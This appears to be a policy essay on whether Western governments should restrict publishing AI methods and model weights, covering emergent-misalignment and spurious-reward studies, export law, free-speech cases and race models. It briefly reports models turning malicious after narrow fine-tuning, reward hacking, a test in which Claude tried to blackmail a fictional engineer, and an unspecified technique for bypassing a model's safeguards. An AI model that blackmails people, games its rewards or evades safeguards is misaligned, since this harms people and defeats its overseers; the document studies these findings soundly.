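Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence against the simplest form of that explanation. They also retrained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to about the same degree. Only OpenAI could run this test on GPT-4o, because it had not released that version.

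For *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used six open models: four from Qwen, one from Google and one from the Allen Institute. Before retraining a model, they measured how far its activations for each of 822 prompts lay from the average for the harmful training examples. After retraining, prompts closer to that average drew worse answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before retraining. These figures somewhat overstate how well distance predicts bad behaviour, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results from the layer that worked best.

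Li and colleagues also found that no single internal direction explained misalignment in all their models. In one test, they trained one copy of an Allen Institute model on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. Removing a direction found in the first copy made the second behave worse. They also reject the popular idea that the model switches to an evil character. When they prompted models to act as such characters, the bad behaviour was unrelated to distance from the harmful examples. But OpenAI found its toxic component in GPT-4o, whose weights Li and colleagues could not examine. Without those weights, outsiders cannot tell whether the two teams disagree about the cause or studied models that work differently.

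### Random rewards and the danger of relying on Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using several kinds of reward, including the random rewards that improved the model. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on a standard set of maths problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain after training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
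| Answers that matched the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Particular wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong or random answers barely helped Llama or Olmo and sometimes made them worse. It also barely helped Qwen on a 2025 competition whose questions were newer than its training data, where its scores changed by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

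Shao and colleagues found that Qwen often wrote Python code as it reasoned, although it couldn't run the code. This habit may help explain why faulty rewards improved its scores. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it, and during training with faulty rewards the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, a model that always used code would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, so the extra code would explain at most about half of the 21.4 points gained with random rewards.

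Random rewards should have no overall effect under GRPO, because they raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues traced the gains from random rewards to a cap on how far a training step can change a token's probability. Suppose the cap is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so the cap sometimes limits decreases but never increases. Training on random rewards therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

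*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two rival explanations, and the question is still open. One is that Qwen had seen the test. It could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers think the cap has too small an effect and that any sufficiently strong model can gain, since they saw gains outside the Qwen family.

*Spurious Rewards* is about mathematics, but safety researchers use the same training methods to study reward hacking, in which a model exploits faults in its scoring instead of doing the task. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A team with only one of these model families might mistake its behavior for that of small models in general.

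### Which models researchers use

There is no good count of the models that safety papers use, but there are counts for AI research more broadly. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models for research. Of the 2026 papers that used several model families, 62.1% used Qwen, 41.3% used Llama and 6.4% used OpenAI's gpt-oss. Of those that used only one family, 22% used Qwen.

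Much of Qwen's share comes from researchers in China. Among papers that used a single model family, Dunivin estimates that Chinese open models account for 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions but only 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Other open models account for 18.5% of the second group. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that, among more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers, *WIRED* found over 60 by American authors that used Qwen.

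Western safety researchers therefore probably depend less on Qwen than the totals suggest. They would also keep their existing copies of Llama, Gemma and Olmo after a ban. The damage would grow over several years, as those models became outdated and most new open ones came from China.

A narrower ban, on releasing only very large models, might do little harm. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Just over half of those published since 2023 used an open model, and the median model size was 8 billion parameters. The ten most common sizes were all 72 billion or below. If safety researchers choose similar sizes, a ban that covered only much larger models would not affect most of their work, at least until they needed bigger ones.

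### The case for withholding anyway

Supporters of restriction can reasonably question how much studying small models teaches us about the most dangerous ones. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as the median model in Dong's sample. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open models and found that the size gap between the models researchers studied and the larger ones they could download grew from 2.7-fold in 2019 and 2020 to 10.3-fold in 2024. These researchers often lacked the hardware or software to study a bigger model, and releasing more weights would not have given them either.

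The strongest closed models are also months ahead of the open ones, and some risks appear in them first. No open model could build browser exploits nearly as well as Claude Mythos Preview, so researchers could not have studied that level of skill in one. But emergent misalignment appeared in both GPT-4o and a much more accessible Qwen model, so an open model can sometimes be a good guide to a closed one. Researchers still have reason to check each time, because the Qwen and Llama results on random rewards show that a finding from one model may not hold in another.

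Another objection is that safety research can make models more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's preferences, partly because they wanted systems to do what people intend. OpenAI later used it to turn language models into ChatGPT, and other developers widely adopted it. Work on supervising AI at tasks too hard for people to check could have a similar effect, since a better way to judge answers also provides better rewards for training.

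A published safety method that also improves performance helps rivals, which is a reason for secrecy if the goal is to protect a national lead. Someone who fears an accident in any country may still want Chinese labs to have the method. Secrecy would also deprive Western companies of some safety techniques. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that closed developers frequently adopt techniques that others have worked out on open models.

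### Do labs keep safety findings to themselves?

If companies already hide important safety research, a rule restricting publication would deprive outsiders of less research than it seems to, but it might also encourage companies to hide more. The evidence that companies already hide it comes mostly from former employees. Former DeepMind researchers said the lab had become particularly cautious about releasing papers that might reflect badly on its Gemini models. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of its safety work went unpublished.

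These accounts are credible, but they don't show how many findings stayed private or whether any of them mattered. Researchers also leave results unpublished because a paper takes weeks to write or the result is minor. No company has published a list of its unpublished findings, so outsiders can't count them.

Companies have a motive to hide bad news about their models. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test, many news stories presented this as a problem with Claude, although later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models. OpenAI has also published Wang's study of how easily GPT-4o turns malicious. But a government rule against sharing sensitive methods could give a less willing company a respectable reason to withhold such findings.

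### Publishing results without recipes

A rule could restrict the publication of training methods but exempt safety findings. Toner told the Senate that the information of most public interest overlaps little with companies' trade secrets. She wants companies to share what their models can do in tests, what goals they train models to pursue, and why they think their precautions are sufficient. She also wants data on how much of the companies' own research AI has taken over, and protection for employees who report dangers.

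Some of this could stay private. Toner suggests sharing test results on weapons and hacking with the government, and letting auditors see sensitive material under confidentiality agreements. A rival would learn little about how to train models from a report that a model can help an amateur make a weapon.

Safety research is harder to divide this way than test results are. Without revealing how OpenAI had built GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues described their harmful training data and included the prompts for generating it, so outsiders could repeat the experiment on other models. But a paper on a better way to supervise a model may consist entirely of a training recipe. Shao's experiment also depended on knowing exactly how GRPO works. If DeepSeek had kept the method secret, academics could not have traced the effect to the cap on probability changes.

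### Access for approved researchers

Companies could also let approved researchers study a model without giving them its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers can run any analysis they like on a model but can't copy its weights. NDIF already runs researchers' experiments on the internals of open models that it hosts. A company could offer a similar service for its closed models, though it would have to stop users from extracting the weights or the design piece by piece.

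*Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that outsiders rarely, if ever, saw a model's internals, training data or raw reasoning. That has begun to change. By June, OpenAI had given METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

Researchers who rely on hosted access also lose it when the company shuts a model down. Of the papers in Dong's sample that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, about a third had used at least one that the company had since shut down. In 1,348 papers, all the closed models used from these companies had been shut down. A fair access scheme would therefore have to keep old models running. It would also have to let in academics whom the company has no commercial reason to help.

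### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outsiders much deeper access in late 2026. Before that, a company could control an evaluator's report quite closely. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

In September Anthropic's chief executive said that outside reviewers should be able to publish their main findings unedited, and OpenAI said much the same days later. But both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, according to the Reuters sources Stan cites. They feared that reviewers working inside a lab could carry its secrets to rivals.

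The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI announced were looser than that. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

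Redactions do less harm if readers know about them. When METR reviewed a February 2026 risk report from Anthropic, it saw five passages that the company had cut from the public version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate where its conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see. Readers still have to trust METR on those points, whereas anyone with enough hardware can check a result from an open model.

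Embedded evaluators could examine the frontier models that academics can't reach, but there are very few such evaluators, and their job is to assess a company's risks rather than pursue their own research questions. The companies also discussed barring reviewers from working at two labs at once. Shao's team ran the same experiment inside Qwen, Llama and Olmo, but under such a rule no single reviewer could do that with both a Claude and a GPT model.

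## Can Western governments restrict publication by law?

American export law lets the government stop companies from sending sensitive technology to particular countries or people, but it exempts nearly everything that is already public. Officials who wanted to restrict publication would have to rewrite that exemption and defend the change in court. This would probably be harder for methods papers than for model weights.

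### What counts as an export

The US Department of Commerce controls exports of goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Its current powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its Bureau of Industry and Security applies them through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so sharing that information in a conversation can count as an export.

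The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines exports to include sending technology out of the United States in any form and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Officials call the second kind a deemed export. Its destination is the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to a Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada would count as an export to Canada.

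The deemed export rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to learn sensitive technical information, as the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains. The rule exempts citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees.

The US Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, and companies can export unlisted items to most countries without a licence unless the particular user or use is restricted. Cremean (2025) writes in *AI Export Controls* that the government has focused on AI hardware and has placed only a few narrow controls on AI software. In January 2020, for example, Commerce began requiring licences for certain neural-network software that analyses satellite and aerial images. It has never listed general methods for training language models.

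### The exclusions for published work and research

Under the published exclusion, the regulations do not cover unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. The exclusion applies to papers in libraries, talks at open conferences and files on public websites. It also applies to a manuscript sent to an editor or reviewer, at home or abroad, if the author intends to make it public once it is accepted. A Google researcher can therefore send such a draft to a reviewer in Beijing without a licence.

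A second exclusion protects fundamental research before it reaches that stage. It covers work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, unless they have accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. It follows President Reagan's 1985 policy that the government should leave fundamental research open as far as possible and classify whatever it needs to keep secret.

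A company loses this protection when it decides to keep its results secret. A lab that plans to publish a new training method can discuss it freely with all its staff. If the lab then decides not to publish, the method becomes subject to the regulations, and the lab would need licences to share it with some foreign employees if Commerce ever listed methods of that kind. This licensing burden would therefore fall mainly on labs that already withhold their work.

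The government can also restrict publication by funding research on condition that it reviews the results first and can refuse permission to publish them. Researchers who accept give up the exclusion from export controls until the government clears their work. This needs no change to export law, but it applies only to people who take government money. Private companies do most frontier AI research, and officials generally cannot classify what a company discovers with its own funds, apart from information about nuclear weapons.

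The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion for published information. The current regulations show how much of its authority the government has chosen to use, and that authority may extend further. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* already lists two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under export control unless its developer meets certain conditions, and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun stay under control even after someone posts them online.

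A third exception could cover the weights of powerful models. Weights resemble the gun files because a recipient can load them into a machine and use them without understanding how they work. A methods paper is more like a book on gunsmithing, which the gun exception does not cover.

### Policy on weights in 2025

The Biden administration issued the first broad control on model weights, known as the AI diffusion rule, in January 2025. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in closely allied countries. The rule did not cover open weights, and it exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one because foreigners could already download a substitute.

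The rule applied even to closed weights produced abroad on certain American-controlled chips, and to versions that someone had since fine-tuned or compressed. But a developer could avoid the rule by publishing the weights.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Mayer Brown's description is safer, because the provision on foreign-made weights was still in the regulations on 17 August 2026. A later administration might therefore not have to write a new rule from scratch.

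The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged American companies to release open models. It left the decision to each developer, but proposed helping start-ups and academics get compute. The plan argued that open models could become standards in business and research around the world. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, says Washington sees this "geostrategic value" in them. So American policy in 2025 was to compete with China's open releases by encouraging American ones.

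### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to two hosted models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that this included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

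Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the flaws found with this technique were minor and that other public models could find them too. Press reports also mentioned fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that these came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

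On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). While the restrictions were in place, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

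Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadian civilians.

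A more basic objection is that using a hosted model may not be an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but not the weights, design or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that using software remotely was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

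The government's best answer is that customers can distil a hosted model. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes recover the source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation may well be easier than recovering source code, but the definition of a release depends on what someone reveals, regardless of how easily the recipient can work out the rest.

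Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That might justify a rule about some answers, but Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any such item.

A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the directive a week later, so the court may never rule on whether access is an export.

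### Why the same power does not reach published work

Even if the courts accepted Commerce's theory, the department could not send a similar letter about published papers or weights. The regulation that Lutnick cited lets officials require a licence for items subject to the export regulations, and published material is not subject to them. Commerce therefore could not use it to make Meta seek a licence for Llama weights that anyone can already download.

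The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the published exclusion might have protected Anthropic too, because so many people could use its models. That seems doubtful. The exclusion requires that people be able to obtain the model itself and pass it on, but customers could only query Fable 5.

Unpublished weights are easier to restrict. They probably count as technology under the export regulations, so officials could require a licence before a company sent them abroad. It is less clear whether the company would need a licence to post them online for everyone. The company would argue that the weights were now published and outside the regulations, while officials might call the upload itself an unlicensed export. For certain encryption software, Commerce settled this by defining an export to include putting the software on a website that foreigners can reach, but it has written no such definition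 for weights.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The last reliable chokepoint for a particular model is before its release.

Officials may also get companies to withhold research without a legal order. In June 2026 OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request, and an executive order that month set up voluntary cooperation on new models. A company with government contracts may find such a request hard to refuse. But in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not use threats of punishment to suppress speech, so a request to withhold papers could be challenged in court if officials backed it with threats.

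### Encryption and foreign substitutes

The United States has tried one-sided control of widely available software before. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, as a weapon. Companies could generally export mass-market programs only with short keys, often 40 bits long. In January 1997 a Berkeley student used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a search for a 128-bit key would take 2⁸⁸ times as long.

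President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list in November 1996 but kept it under special rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still stated that the usual guidance for exporters, including the part on published technology, did not apply to this encryption software.

Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling their own encryption products. In their June 1999 survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and colleagues counted 805 hardware and software products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. They judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average.

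The total somewhat overstates the competition, since only 167 of the products used one of the strong algorithms the team listed, though that still gave foreign buyers plenty of choice. One of the researchers also worked for Network Associates, an American company that sold encryption software and stood to gain from looser rules.

In January 2000 the US government let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. Developers could post source code online if they notified the government. Foreign competition was one reason for the change, but American companies had also lobbied hard, Congress was considering a bill to force looser rules, and the government was defending lawsuits. The survey supports the view that one-sided control was failing, but it can't show how much each pressure contributed.

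The controls did keep encryption weak in many ordinary products for much of the 1990s, which made American intelligence agencies' work easier. Some browsers and websites still supported the short export-era keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using those keys.

Encryption is a closer precedent for restricting AI methods than for restricting frontier weights. A competent programmer could turn published mathematics into a strong cipher on a home computer, and a well-equipped lab can similarly implement a training technique once it knows the idea. But very few companies can train a frontier model. Foreign buyers in 1999 could also get encryption as strong as anything American, whereas in the summer of 2026 Chinese open models could replace some restricted American ones, but not for the hardest hacking tasks.

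### Are papers and weights speech?

The lawsuits over encryption also raised free speech questions. In the early 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he would need a licence to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. He sued, and in 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court panel ruled for him.

The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it later. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. Under the encryption rules, officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not have the officials' decisions reviewed in court.

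The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The court sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed, and said that judges could consider what code does as well as what it expresses.

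Neither of these lawsuits produced a final ruling that upheld a licence requirement for publication. But Hoefer writes that the debates after them settled that the government can control intangible code, which is a fair description of later practice.

A methods paper has the strongest claim to protection, because it is ordinary scientific writing. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Given how hard it was to suppress an article on the hydrogen bomb, the government would struggle to justify banning a paper on a cheaper way to train a chatbot, particularly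 if Chinese labs had published something equivalent.

Weights are harder to classify. People don't read a model's billions of numbers for ideas, so weights look more like object code, which the *Bernstein* panel did not rule on. A court might also follow a 2001 decision about software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did. A government could similarly argue that it was restricting a model's ability to hack computers rather than any message.

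Researchers study model weights to learn how models work, and developers publish weights partly to make that possible. A court could decide that this exchange deserves protection even though most people who download a model only want to run it. The government could more easily defend a narrow rule about models with a demonstrated dangerous ability than a ban on all large open models.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unsettled whether weights are speech. These would be protections such as those in the Supreme Court's older film censorship cases, which require a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to enforce a refusal, and carry the burden of proof there. A licensing law with these protections, none of which were in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic,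 would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights were speech.

People in the United States also have some right to receive foreign publications, which matters if officials try to keep Chinese models out. By September 2026, Lawfare reported, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations had warned against broad limits on open models. The main sanctions law bars the president from blocking "informational materials", a phrase Congress wrote with books and films in mind. The company that sued over the June directive argued that the phrase also covers AI models, but no court has decided whether it does.

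### The duty to consider foreign technology

Before Commerce controls an emerging technology, officials must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how effective they would be, under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. The 2018 Act's statement of policy adds that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective on items widely available from foreign sources. If other countries have not joined a U.S. control within three years, officials may decide whether national security justifies keeping the control.

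Good Chinese substitutes therefore weaken the legal case for a restriction as well as the practical case. Cremean applies these factors to AI and concludes that many controls on software would be ineffective.

The duty only requires officials to consider foreign substitutes, and they can still restrict the technology. Cremean expects courts to uphold most export decisions, and the 2018 Act exempts those decisions from much of the ordinary law on judicial review. Lutnick's letter relied on this same section of the code, which calls for several agencies to identify emerging technologies together. Yet Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the directive had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

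Hoefer contrasts controlling models based on their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what is already available, with controlling every model that has a sensitive ability. The statutory factors favour the first approach, but Hoefer thinks officials may drift towards the second because it is easier to administer. A serious argument for the second approach is that nobody can take an ability back after it has spread.

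### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in June 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of items subject to the export regulations. This would strengthen the government's position in a dispute like Anthropic's, but the act would not cover published papers or weights because they are not subject to those regulations.

Other bills have come closer to restricting publication. The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have given Commerce clearer authority over exports of AI systems, and its supporters hoped it would remove obstacles to controlling open models, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban Americans from trading AI technology with China or collaborating with Chinese AI researchers. Congress has not passed the bill, which critics feared could make downloading DeepSeek's models a crime.

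### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's export regulation exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, much as American rules do. The European Commission keeps a common list of controlled items, mostly to match international agreements, and member states can add their own controls for public security. CEPA reported during the Biden administration that the Commission was assessing whether to impose export controls on AI.

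The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious systemic risk. A recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded. The Act also increases openness by requiring developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Any limit on publishing papers would have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which says that scientific research shall be "free of constraint", although governments can justify proportionate limits.

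British law protects publication more explicitly. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not use export controls to interfere with ordinary scientific communication, or with making information public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it has to. A minister could try to meet that test for a model that helps people make weapons, but would find it much harder for a general training technique that Chinese labs had already published.

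Britain already requires students and researchers from many countries to get clearance before they can work on certain sensitive technologies at its universities. This limits who learns about unpublished work without stopping anyone from publishing it.

These differences would leave gaps in any American rule. Mistral could keep releasing weights from Paris unless France or the EU also restricted them, and British universities could keep publishing methods their American colleagues had to withhold.

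## What coordination would make restriction work?

Other governments would also have to restrict publication to close the gaps in an American rule. Whether the United States should want China to join them depends on what each country could share and on the restriction's purpose.

### Two countries with one method each

Suppose the West has 10 units of compute and a method that triples efficiency, while China has 1 unit and a different method that doubles it. The two gains multiply, so a lab that knows both methods gets six times as much from its chips. Each side can publish its method or withhold it.

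| Who withholds | West's effective compute | China's effective compute | West's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 6 | 10 to 1 |
| Only the West | 60 | 2 | 30 to 1 |
| Only China | 30 | 6 | 5 to 1 |
| Both | 30 | 2 | 15 to 1 |

In the example, withholding research triples the West's lead if the West does it and halves that lead if China does it, regardless of what the other side does. Neither side needs an agreement to withhold, so if governments and labs cared only about who was ahead, both sides would already be doing it. Chinese labs publish because it brings them users, free testing and recruits, which the example leaves out.

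Someone who wants the West to stay ahead should therefore be wary of asking China to stop publishing methods. The West's lead is 30 to 1 when it alone withholds but falls to 15 to 1 when China does too, because the West can no longer read China's method. Joint secrecy still gives the West a bigger lead than joint publication, but only because its method is better. If both methods tripled efficiency, the lead would be 10 to 1 whether both sides published or both withheld.

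Someone who wants AI to slow down everywhere, by contrast, needs China to withhold too. If only the West withholds, it still has 60 effective units, so the frontier moves just as fast. The West's total falls to 30 only if China withholds. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as in the single-method example, withholding by both sides sets the West back about six months and China about nine. The real effect on the West could be larger, because the example treats the West as one lab and so leaves out the slowdown from Western labs hiding methods from one another.

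Most governments care about both their own progress and their rival's. A simple way to express this is a score

*U = ln(own effective compute) − k × ln(rival's effective compute).*

A government that ignores its rival has *k* = 0, and one that cares only about the ratio has *k* = 1. Withholding research lowers the rival's compute and leaves one's own unchanged, so it raises a government's score whenever *k* is above zero. If both governments have *k* = 0.5, each therefore has a reason to withhold, but both are worse off when both do so than when both publish. The West's score falls from 3.20 to 3.05, and China's falls from −0.26 to −1.01. Both would benefit from an agreement to keep publishing.

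That remains true for any *k* below about 0.63. Between 0.63 and 1.58, the West prefers joint secrecy and China prefers joint openness, so a deal would require one to compensate the other. Above 1.58, both prefer joint secrecy and would reach it without an agreement.

Restricting weights to keep them from criminals does need an agreement, because criminals can use the best model that anyone releases. Suppose Western labs withhold a model with a hacking ability of 10 and a Chinese lab releases one with an ability of 8. Criminals then have a model with an ability of 8, and they will have less only if every lab that can reach 8 holds back. The most permissive lab therefore determines how well the restriction works.

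### Openness in models of AI races

A close race may also make developers careless. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they first circulated in 2013. In their model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to succeed itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

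If all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the leader can afford a safety level of

*s = Δ / e,*

up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care than that, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to 0.3, the chance rises to 70%. But if enmity then falls to 0.5, the chance returns to 40%, so in this model halving the hostility is worth as much as doubling the lead.

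Bostrom applied this reasoning to publication in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that openness would mostly benefit society in the short term. But near the arrival of very advanced AI, sharing code, science and possibly information about capabilities could mean that the leader would lose the race if it used any safety method that slowed it down. He considered openness about safety measures and developers' goals more clearly beneficial.

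The formula gives some support to unilateral restriction, since a longer lead leaves more room for caution, but this helps only if the leader uses that room to improve safety. A restriction that the rival sees as hostile could also raise enmity (*e*). If secrecy increases the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster goes up from 40% to 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's capabilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later examined international technology races with more uncertainty about who would win, and found that knowing rivals' capabilities does not always increase the danger. Two rivals who learn that they are nearly level may both cut corners, but a leader who learns that it is far ahead can take its time. Governments that agree to exchange test results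 could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the results.

### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

Physicists tried to agree to withhold fission results in 1939, soon after German chemists split the uranium atom. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. On 2 February, Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who was likely to look for the neutrons, and raised the idea of keeping such results private. Joliot's team found the neutrons and published the result in *Nature* in March.

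Szilard and his allies tried again, by cable, to persuade physicists to withhold their results. Fermi went along reluctantly, and leading British physicists were willing to help. Joliot refused, partly because some American results had already reached the press. On 22 April his team reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is lower but still enough for a chain reaction. Within days, German scientists wrote to their government about uranium's possible uses in war. By then, Szilard and Fermi had given up and published their own measurements.

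The silence held only after the war had changed who was publishing. In June 1940 Germany occupied Paris, and Joliot's two main collaborators escaped to Britain. That month the American journal *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper on the first element heavier than uranium, a step toward plutonium. British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, then persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee that could ask authors to delay publication.

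Breit's scheme protected authors' claims to a discovery because journals recorded the date they received each paper. Louis Turner's article on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium reached *Physical Review* in May 1940 and appeared in 1946. AI researchers would probably be more willing to accept a delay if they could prove in the same way that they were first.

But Breit's agreement was among people who feared the same enemy, and Germany did not have to consent, so it resembles a pact among Western countries more than one between the United States and China. Breit also needed the help of relatively few journals. An AI lab can put a paper on its own website, so no editor can hold it back.

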